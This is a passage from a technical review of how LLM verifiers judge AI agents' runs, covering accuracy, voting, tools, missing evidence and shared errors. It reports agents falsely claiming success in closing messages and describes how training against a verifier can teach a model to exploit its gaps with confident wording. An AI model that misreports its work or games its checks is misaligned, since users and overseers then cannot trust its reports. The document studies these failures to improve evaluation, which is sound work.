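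Judging runs can be much easier in other settings. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement with people and a kappa of 0.94 for a judge that selects training runs in its 16 applications. Three annotators scored 960 of these runs without seeing the judge's scores. They found that 475 of the 480 runs the judge accepted had fully succeeded, as had 25 of the 480 it rejected. These labels are more independent than those for the 106 web runs, but they do not show how well the judge would work outside the 16 applications.

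### What the choice of verifier does to a score

GPT-5, working through a browser, scored 90.6% on the WebVoyager tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier, and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. In nearly all the disagreements, the benchmark's verifier was more lenient. It passed 72% of the runs that the Universal Verifier rejected, and rejected only 2% of the runs that the Universal Verifier passed. GPT-5's score was also lower under the Universal Verifier on Online-Mind2Web, where it fell from 62.0% to 48.6%, and on WebTailBench, where it fell from 62.5% to 39.9%.

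The native verifier also narrows the gap between agents' scores. On the WebVoyager tasks, GPT-5 leads Fara-7B by 16 points under the native verifier and by 33 points under the Universal Verifier. A verifier that passes most wrong results raises the weaker agent's score more, because that agent produces more wrong results.

The Universal Verifier rejected 31% of Fara-7B's successful runs, but that rate cannot be used to correct GPT-5's 71.0% upwards. At that rate, the verifier would have passed at most 69% of GPT-5's runs, even if all of them had succeeded. It passed 71%, so its false negative rate must have been lower on GPT-5's runs than on Fara-7B's. GPT-5's true success rate may well lie between the two verdicts, but finding it would require human labels for some of GPT-5's runs.

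On Online-Mind2Web, 64.9% of GPT-5's runs were process successes, 16 percentage points more than the outcome success rate. In many of the runs that succeeded only on process, the agent presumably worked sensibly but hit a blocked page or an unavailable product. Training the agent better would do little to prevent such failures.

### Graded scores

A language model produces text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. When asked for a score from 1 to 5, an ordinary LLM judge keeps only the most probable number. Suppose the model gives one run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another run 60% and 40%. Both runs receive a 5. Averaging the scores, weighted by probability, gives 4.9 and 4.6 instead, which shows the difference between the runs.

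Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, build a verifier on this average. They also repeat each judgment and split it into several criteria. For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the run meets the specification, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors. The score is

R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(g) × g

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats and p(g) is the probability of score g. The sum runs over all criteria, repeats and possible scores.

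In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Of two runs, the correct one checked the new query against the old one on the original database, while the wrong one used a modified copy. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale compared the runs 100 times. It preferred the correct run 12 times and scored them equally 88 times. The verifier, which averaged over probabilities on a 20-point scale, preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The finer scale therefore turned some ties into mistakes, but many more into correct choices.

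On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues measured how often the verifier scored a successful run above a failed one, and each refinement improved that rate by a few percentage points. A finer scale raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%, and making 16 judgments instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Using all three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

The main use for these scores is to choose the best of several attempts at a task.

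| Task set | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Attempt chosen by the verifier | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible gain on the command-line tasks and 25% on the programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts and the verifier together scored 1.4 points higher than the 76.8% that Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have scored alone. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

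A ranking does not show whether the best attempt is good enough, because all five may be wrong. The scores would also be hard to turn into a pass mark. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 180 Terminal-Bench runs with GPT-5.6-luna. That model's probabilities are not available, so it had to write its scores as text. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, although every task had both successful and failed runs.

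### Repeated judgments and majority votes

A cheaper change is to ask for several verdicts and take the majority. The Universal Verifier can repeat its last steps, which are the scoring with screenshots, the check for side effects and the outcome verdict. It then takes the median process score and the majority outcome.

Voting can correct only errors that vary from one judgment to the next. If a verifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three judgments is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If all three judgments are wrong on the same runs, the majority is still right 80% of the time.

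Measured gains are usually closer to the second case. When Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 whole-number scores from GPT-5.5 on pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%. The share of ties fell from 10.9% to 5.0%, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. They also gave GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce a probability-weighted score. A single judgment of this kind was right 80.1% of the time, better than the 16 averaged scores, and using 16 raised accuracy only to 81.2%. Repetition helped more when the task was to tell from videos which of two robots had made more progress. Accuracy on that task rose from 81.5% with one judgment to 87.4% with eight.

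### Verifiers that inspect the result

All these verifiers judge a run from its record, so they cannot check anything the record leaves out. A verifier with tools can open the file, query the database or run the program. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what this adds. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks that involved web research, files and databases, or office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they recreated the state the agent had left so that the verifier could examine it.

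F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek, and smallest for databases, at 2 points for GPT-5-mini and 6 for DeepSeek.

The error rates show where tools help. The table gives DeepSeek's, in percent, without tools and then with them.

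| Task | Wrong results passed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 44 → 41 | 30 → 17 |
| In-depth web research | 21 → 36 | 49 → 17 |
| Files | 50 → 49 | 30 → 9 |
| Databases | 70 → 57 | 11 → 6 |
| Presentations | 11 → 11 | 54 → 21 |
| Text documents | 39 → 28 | 25 → 17 |
| Spreadsheets | 33 → 19 | 28 → 21 |

With tools, DeepSeek rejected fewer correct results in every group, but it still passed about half of the wrong results on file tasks and more than half on database tasks. On in-depth research, it passed more wrong results than before. GPT-5-mini's improvement was more even, and its false positive rate on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9%. Some groups are small (only 24 runs were on text documents), and for broad web research, six language models set the labels by majority vote.

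Tools do not make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. In most of its errors, DeepSeek had used its tools but misread what they returned or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, a judge had to decide whether an agent had fixed a fault in a program, when the agent had only added an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and analysed that line at length, but never examined the part with the fault. To do better, it would have had to find the fault on its own, which is most of the original task.

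Sun, Yu and colleagues reduced false passes by restricting what counts as evidence and letting the verifier abstain. The verifier can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement has been met. It needs evidence from two separate checks to mark a requirement as unmet. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it passed 13.9% of the wrong results, compared with 27.9% for a single-call judge on the same model. It reached a decision on 78% of the runs and was right on 88.7% of those. With the undecided runs counted as failures, its accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.4% for the judge. The reference labels come from OSWorld's coded checks, which also have errors.

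Agent-as-a-Verifier goes furthest in separating the evidence from the agent's account. One model lists the claims in the agent's record, and another lists the requirements the finished work must meet. The second model receives only the task and basic information about the starting state, so the agent's account cannot lower the standard. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it on a copy of the final environment and review whether it was adequate. A check that crashes counts as no evidence. Ordinary code then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted", and saves the evidence so that a person can repeat the checks.

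Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five recorded runs, some successful and some failed. Their verifier ranked a successful run first on 30 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24 with the same model, and on about 28 in its best published set-up. The comparison may favour their verifier, because a task also counted if a successful run tied for first place, and a five-verdict scale produces ties more easily than a continuous score.

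The six failures had three causes. In two tasks, the verifier passed a wrong result because it treated the agent's own files as the correct reference. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read a clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. One check, for example, needed an image-recognition model that could not run in the verifier's isolated environment.

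The verifier can also report failed checks to an agent while the agent is still working. With this feedback, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems instead of 8. But the runs with feedback took about ten times as long, and the agent might also have solved more on its own with extra time. Each task ran only once in each condition.

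Reproducing the result can expose a gap in coded tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and the output had to satisfy an equation given in the task. The program passed the official tests, which checked one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix with some very large entries for which rounding errors made the answer break the equation. Few users would enter such a matrix, but the program was wrong by the wording of the task. A comparison that takes the official tests as the truth would count this correct rejection as the verifier's mistake.

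## How often LLM verifiers are wrong, and why

In published tests, LLM verifiers' agreement with people ranges from near-perfect to chance level. This depends only partly on the choice of model. It also depends on the evidence the verifier receives and the criteria it applies. A verifier's error rate can also change once agents are selected or trained to pass its checks.

### Misleading evidence

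*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark for LLM judges of web agents. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks such as shopping, posting in forums and office administration. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Of the 12 LLM judges compared with the experts, the most precise used GPT-4o. Its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. It recognised 83.1% of the successes. The coded checks from the benchmarks that supplied the tasks were more precise (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One check rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name.

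Some of the judges' errors came from accepting false claims in the agent's written reasoning. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop's page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted this claim. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, then wrote that the filter was on. The judge repeated this in its own reasoning and passed the run. Judges also made mistakes when the agent's account was accurate. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent reported that it had put the cereal in the cart, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

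The 70% ceiling applies to the judges and tasks of early 2025, and some later verifiers have done much better. The judge in *CUA-Universe* was nearly always right about the runs it accepted. The Universal Verifier accepted few wrong results, though its precision was still poor where most runs had failed.

Advani studied the harder problem of telling a false success from a real one when the agent sounds equally confident in both. The main data are 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, where code had already checked the final state. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching each closing message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion. Phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", or a transfer to a human, counted as admissions of failure. Advani classed failed runs with only a claim as false successes, those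 with only an admission as honest failures, and those with both or neither as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether the agent's help has worked. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but with only one such domain, other differences could explain the low figure. False successes also made up only 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, compared with 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and there it often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

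In the second data set, AppWorld, agents handle simulated email, payments, music and shopping through API calls. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need text patterns to identify their claims. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", and also excluded runs that ended without a status. This left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had reported success. The share was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false. Both designs ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

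Five judges then assessed whether the agent had completed the task in each of 295 sampled τ²-bench runs and gave a confidence level for each verdict. The table gives each judge's AUROC for separating false successes from true ones.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
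| Transcript without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Full transcript and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| User requests and tool results only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Full transcript, with instructions to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full transcript and the task's specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

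The best AUROC was 0.640, and many of the others were close to guessing. Advani attributes this to judges rewarding confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave failed runs in which the agent admitted failure a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which it claimed completion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because failures are easy to judge when the agent admits them. Removing the agent's closing message is a more direct test. It raised the AUROC of three judges by 0.03 to 0.08, made almost no difference to Llama's, and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Each figure is based on about 200 runs, which makes an AUROC near 0.6 uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the closing message probably accounts for only part of the problem.

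Advani's choice of runs also made the test unusually hard. Every false success contains a confident phrase by definition, while a true success may be a correct refusal that ends with an apology. A judge that gives any weight to wording will do worse on this selection than on failures in general. The text patterns seem sound, since a manual check of 200 clear cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels. But the benchmark's verdicts contain some mistakes, as Cao's audit of the airline tasks showed, and a judge that correctly disagrees with one of them is scored as wrong.

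The judges also could not look at the database. Sonnet scored 0.576 with the full transcript and 0.632 when it was also given the task's specification, so the extra information seemed to help. It also helped GPT-4o, though not Llama. Advani argues instead that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Sonnet did no better with the specification than with a transcript that left out the closing message (0.640). The transcripts do contain usable clues, because a simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark.

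The AppWorld test shows very little about how often judges are wrong. It measured how well they separated false successes from honest failures, and the best AUROC was 0.54. But both groups were failed runs, so a perfect judge would have rejected them all with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

### Newer judges on the same benchmark

Most of Advani's judges were old by late 2026. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) used newer ones in *GAUGE*, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on about 3,700 transcripts from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. They gave the judges two roles. As a customer, the judge received only the conversation and rated how satisfying it felt. As a supervisor, it also received the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, with instructions to put following policy and resolving the task first. Three people separately rated their satisfaction with 150 of the conversations.

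| Rater | AUROC for success | Failures among accepted runs | Failures among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as customer | 0.49 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Judge as supervisor | 0.73 | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Three people rating satisfaction | 0.44 | 57.5% | 57.3% |

The human ratings contained no information about whether the agent had done the task. Among deliberately impaired versions of one agent, the one whose conversation broke off mid-task got the highest human rating, 4.6 out of 7. The judges' satisfaction ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 to 0.85, so a company that validated its judge against these ratings would have found excellent agreement but still not known how often its agent succeeded.

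As a supervisor, the judge was much more useful, but one in five of the runs it accepted had failed. Its score of 0.73 is not directly comparable with Advani's 0.64, because it had to separate successes from all failures, including those the agent had reported, so some of the improvement over the older judges may come from easier cases. The judge's two roles are easier to compare because the models and transcripts were the same. The combination of better evidence and a question about the outcome improved the judge from guessing to moderate accuracy.

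### Missing evidence

On many customer-service tasks, even an attentive reader cannot tell from the conversation whether the agent succeeded. A correct refusal and a failure to act can both end in a polite transfer to a human, and the difference is recorded in the database. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested an LLM judge on τ-bench transcripts without giving it any calibration examples. The judge rejected 97% of the runs, including all 64 successes. A poorly placed cut-off could have caused this, so the researchers also ranked the runs by the probability of failure that the model assigned. The ranking was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.433. This was one judge with one prompt, and the paper notes that a judge with the task's specification and access to the database would face a different problem.

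In other cases the evidence exists but never reaches the verifier. Systems often shorten a long history before passing it on, or show only a subagent's final answer. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect by showing seven verifier models the same runs with some steps hidden. The runs came from four benchmarks, and the verifiers had to judge such things as whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe, or which of two runs was better.

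The team hid steps in three ways and measured what share of the verdicts that had been correct on the full record became wrong or disappeared. The share was 31.0% when one summary action replaced several low-level steps, 30.9% when a subagent's result was shown without its work, and 20.3% when part of the earlier history was cut.

What happened to the lost verdicts depended on the verifier's instructions. The table covers the first way of hiding steps.

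| Instructions to the verifier | Correct verdict became wrong | Correct verdict became no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite evidence and decide whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cite evidence, then audit the first verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct verifier kept the most correct verdicts, but nearly all the ones it lost became wrong answers. The stricter verifiers mostly abstained instead, which takes human time but doesn't mislead anyone. A fourth verifier could request the hidden steps but still lost 25% of its correct verdicts.

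Showing the missing steps again restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but not all of this recovery came from the evidence. In a smaller test with two models, the full record restored 74% to 83%, but asking again with the same incomplete record also restored 23% to 33%, evidently because the verifier was unstable.

Verifiers can also miss evidence that is present but small. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making small changes to desktop runs that people had confirmed as successes. Some changes turned a success into a near-miss, such as a file saved under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking wrong folder. Others, such as a resized window or an extra tab, were harmless and left the task complete. The verifier, which works much like WebJudge, wrongly passed 12% of the near-misses and correctly passed 94% of the harmless variants.

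At these rates, about 11% of the verifier's passes would be wrong if an agent produced equal numbers of successes and near-misses, and about a third if it produced four near-misses for every success. The verifier received its screenshots at reduced size to save money, which may have made slightly wrong file names harder to read. Real agents' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones the team constructed.

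Missing evidence leads to false rejections as well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways judges of phone agents overlook real successes. The judges rely too heavily on the last screenshot and miss proof from earlier steps. Some changes, such as deleting an item from a database, leave nothing to see. After an action that cannot be undone, such as publishing a post, a judge may reject the run because no screen confirmed it.

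### Missing criteria

An LLM judge can detect a fault and still have no suitable place to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent from their own company, Lumivate. The agent takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. After each test conversation, an LLM judge scores the agent on understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising its service. The judge can also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate then passes or fails the conversation.

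In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote such notes on 125. In 114 of these, the notes concerned the contents of the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had no category for either, and filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations. It did not use the judge's scores or notes, because its developers had programmed it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge noted a quality problem.

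This was a failure to act on the notes, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented it. Anyone with the logs can also reproduce the finding without human labels by counting the notes and the gate's decisions.

It is less clear how often the judge misses a problem. The "one in five" in the title rests partly on a batch in which people found nine recurring problems and the automatic pipeline captured two. With so few problems, the true capture rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In another batch of 100 conversations, a human analyst confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none, but those misses were the gate's, not the judge's.

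Some problems are hard to notice because the evidence is spread over several messages. In one test, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, then tells the agent to confirm the order. A judge that scores each reply separately cannot easily tell whether the agent is still tracking the right order. In another test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. The judge needs to check the allergy against the cart, but it has no category for safety. Across all batches, people found 30 recurring problems. Half concerned safety, safeguards, recovery from mistakes or keeping track of the order, and the judge had no category for any of these.

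The notes may also have contained many false alarms. Two people reviewed 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and between them found defects in 16 (20%). The judge had noted a possible bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are similar, most of the notes were wrong or concerned problems that both reviewers missed. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories as grounds for failing a conversation, but they have not tested this. If the gate had blocked every conversation with a possible bug in the existing notes, it would have blocked more than half of them.

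The study covers a single agent, and the program that generated the conversations favoured long, complicated orders. The judge would probably miss less on ordinary orders.

Even a complete list of criteria doesn't settle how to check each one. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort 832 conditions from various rules into those that code can settle and those that need judgement. Suppose a firm has to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement. If a system also uses code to decide whether the conflict is material, it may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

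The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones code could settle, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all the models favoured code, assigning it between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement.

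One of those rules forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly agreed. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so checking that field would only repeat the agent's claim, even though it seems to settle the question. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement. A newer reasoning model did worse than the original four and assigned 92% of these conditions to code.

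### Shared mistakes

Accepting an answer only when all four models agreed worked well for Rhodes on the regulations, where the models' errors ran in opposite directions. When all four said that code could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time, according to reference labels supplied by a language model. On the credit agent's rules, where the models erred in the same direction, unanimous answers were right for only 34 of 41 conditions (83%). Calling every condition checkable by code would have been right 67% of the time.

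The same problem limits panels of LLM judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

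n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were independent (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always erred on the same items (φ = 1). The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

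Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language questions and on a task where judges pick the better of two replies. The last column gives the accuracy predicted by a simulation in which judges have the same individual error rates but make their mistakes independently.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
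| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two replies | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the expected share would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When the judges reasoned step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

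The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because you need labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge. Kohli also included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But the correlation was just as high on the last task in the table, where the answers are fixed.

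None of these tasks involved agents. Judges of agent runs may share even more mistakes, because they usually all read the same transcript. If the refund is missing from the database and the transcript doesn't show it, nine judges have no more evidence than one. Replacing one of them with a query to the payment record would probably help more than adding a tenth judge.

### Agents selected or trained to pass

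A verifier's false positive rate depends on the set of wrong results used to measure it. If agents or their developers start using its verdicts to decide which results to keep, the wrong results that remain are the ones it tends to pass.

A verifier is more likely to let a wrong result through when the agent can keep trying. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of an agent's wrong results, and the agent is given a task it cannot do. A single attempt has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent can make up to ten attempts, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided the verifier's errors are independent. The verifier's error rate on each attempt is still 10%, but the user sees only the attempt that passed.

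Training has a similar but lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results the verifier passes, which makes the model more likely to produce similar results, including wrong ones. If confident closing messages raise the chance of passing, the model will learn to write them whether or not the work is done. Its failures gradually become harder for that verifier to detect, so an error rate measured before this training is likely to be too low for the trained model.

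Advani measured a small version of this effect. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to report success confidently, while the agents' actions and the final database stayed the same. In one example, the agent could not process a refund and had offered a transfer, but the rewritten message told the customer that the money would arrive within three to five business days. Among the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 (24%). This is the study's clearest evidence that wording alone can change verdicts. The classifier trained on word patterns was affected about as often, changing its answer on 10 of the 50.

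GPT-4o wrote each of these messages once, without feedback on whether the judge accepted it. A model in training gets that feedback many times and could find wording that works more often. But the judges kept their verdict in about three-quarters of cases, presumably because the rest of the transcript still showed that the agent had failed. A verifier that checks the database would not be affected by the closing message, though a model in training could still exploit gaps in what the verifier checks.

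Developers can limit the damage by using a separate verifier only for measurement, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the one they trained against. They can also have people label a fresh sample of the trained agent's runs. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend rechecking a judge against verified outcomes whenever the configuration changes, instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Where LLM verifiers have been adequate

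LLM verifiers can rank agents well even when many of their individual verdicts are wrong. The supervisor-style judge in *GAUGE* put 25 agent configurations in nearly the same order as the benchmark's checks, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When two configurations were far apart in true success rate, it ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. Errors on single runs partly cancel out over many tasks if they affect all agents in roughly the same way.

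The ranking was much less reliable for agents of similar quality. When the true success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the judge ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs (uncertainty range 12% to 50%). Bodhwani and colleagues also found that judges favoured agents from their own model family by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Developers can therefore use such a judge to detect a badly broken new version, but it is a poor way to choose between two good versions.

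Individual verdicts have also been accurate on some kinds of task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on phone tasks. For four of its benchmarks, the table shows the accuracy of the best combination and of the one a developer would have chosen from results on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs | Best judge in hindsight | Judge chosen from the other benchmarks |
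|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench | 220 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| AndroidWorld | 205 | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| A3 | 154 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| AndroidArena | 151 | 92.1% | 92.1% |

A developer who had no labelled runs from a new benchmark and relied on the other benchmarks instead would have lost at most 4.5 points. That is much less than one would expect from the differences between verifiers on web tasks.

Xie and colleagues had people check the verifier's verdicts on 100 of the desktop tasks they generated, and 88% were correct. The checkers agreed with each other only moderately well (kappa of 0.74), so some of the remaining 12% may have been debatable. The team used the verifier to decide whether each short subtask had worked before building a longer task on it. These subtasks took at most ten steps and mostly left their results on the screen, which gave the verifier far better evidence than a customer-service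 transcript gives about whether a refund was issued.

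## Which cases need a person, and how people decide them

A person can settle some cases that code and language models leave unresolved. But a reviewer given the same vague task and incomplete evidence as the verifier can't add much, so it helps to find out why a run is ambiguous before deciding who should judge it.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The task has two readings | The base of a bracket could be 40 mm or 48 mm deep | Ask whoever set the task, then rewrite it |
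| The environment blocked a competent agent | A server crashes, or a website demands a login | Rerun after a technical fault; otherwise record a failure and its cause |
| The evidence is incomplete | The verifier reads only the agent's last message | Get the missing evidence, or label the run "undetermined" |
| A valid alternative differs from the reference | The agent sets an alarm for 3:00 instead of 3:45 | Human verdict, then repair the check |
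| Verifiers disagree | Code rejects a change that a language model accepts | Look for one of the causes above, or a plain mistake |

### Sorting the ambiguous cases

Agents are responsible for filling some gaps in a task. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office and personal tasks across 35 simulated services, such as email, calendars and payments. In one task, a bakery worker asks the agent to add bread rolls and croissants to a customer's order but gives no quantities. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the quantities and recorded six rolls and 24 croissants. In another run, under a different agent framework, the same model recorded one of each without asking. The second run clearly failed, even though the request was incomplete, because the agent could have asked.

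The same task doesn't say whether the customer has paid a deposit. The reference solution enters "YES", the successful run entered "PENDING", and the verifier accepts both. Accepting both works when the difference is harmless, but when it matters, a reviewer who picks one is only guessing what the user wanted, so the question has to go back to whoever set the task.

When a technical fault spoils a run, the task needs to be rerun, because a human verdict on the spoiled run would not measure the agent's work. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive results from subagents while still working. Human auditors checked 405 of the runs and agreed with the automatic verdicts on 96.6% of the scored items. Every disagreement came from an infrastructure failure. The team searched all its records for the same faults, fixed the environment and reran the affected tasks,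 but kept the failures that the models themselves had caused.

Trying again won't get an agent past a login page or put a sold-out product back in stock, so the outcome remains a failure. A person may have to decide whether the agent is to blame. Rosset and colleagues excuse the agent for such obstacles, but not for giving up after a single failed attempt.

Missing evidence is often in a part of the record that the verifier did not check. One of MultiVerse's LLM verifiers reads only the agent's closing message, and it rejected two correct answers that the agent had given earlier in the conversation. Showing it the whole conversation would probably have been enough to prevent these errors. If the evidence no longer exists, "undetermined" is the right label, because people tend to fill gaps in the agent's favor. An annotator working for Rosset and colleagues at first accepted an agent's list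 of services at UPS pick-up points. The services sounded normal for UPS, but none of them appeared in any screenshot.

A human verdict is most useful when the requirement is clear and the evidence is complete, but the agent found a solution that the verifier's author did not foresee. In MultiVerse, a coded check rejected a message that postponed a software deployment because the message contained the words "deploy tonight". Anyone reading the message can see the check was wrong. In the bakery task, the reference solution sets a preparation alarm for 3:45 and the successful run set one for 3:00, both before the 5:00 delivery. Once a person has accepted such a solution, the author should change the check so that nobody has to judge the same case again.

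When verifiers disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show what. In 19,850 MultiVerse attempts, both code and a language model checked the final state of the databases. Code rejected 561 attempts that the model accepted, and the model rejected 998 that code accepted. Yang and colleagues had another language model review a sample of these cases. Based on that review, an estimated 415 or so of the code's rejections and 523 or so of the first model's were mistaken. If those estimates are roughly right, about 60% of the disputed rejections were mistaken, so failing every disputed attempt would usually be wrong. The team used the disagreements to find and loosen overly strict checks.

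### The CAD study: one sentence behind ten disagreements

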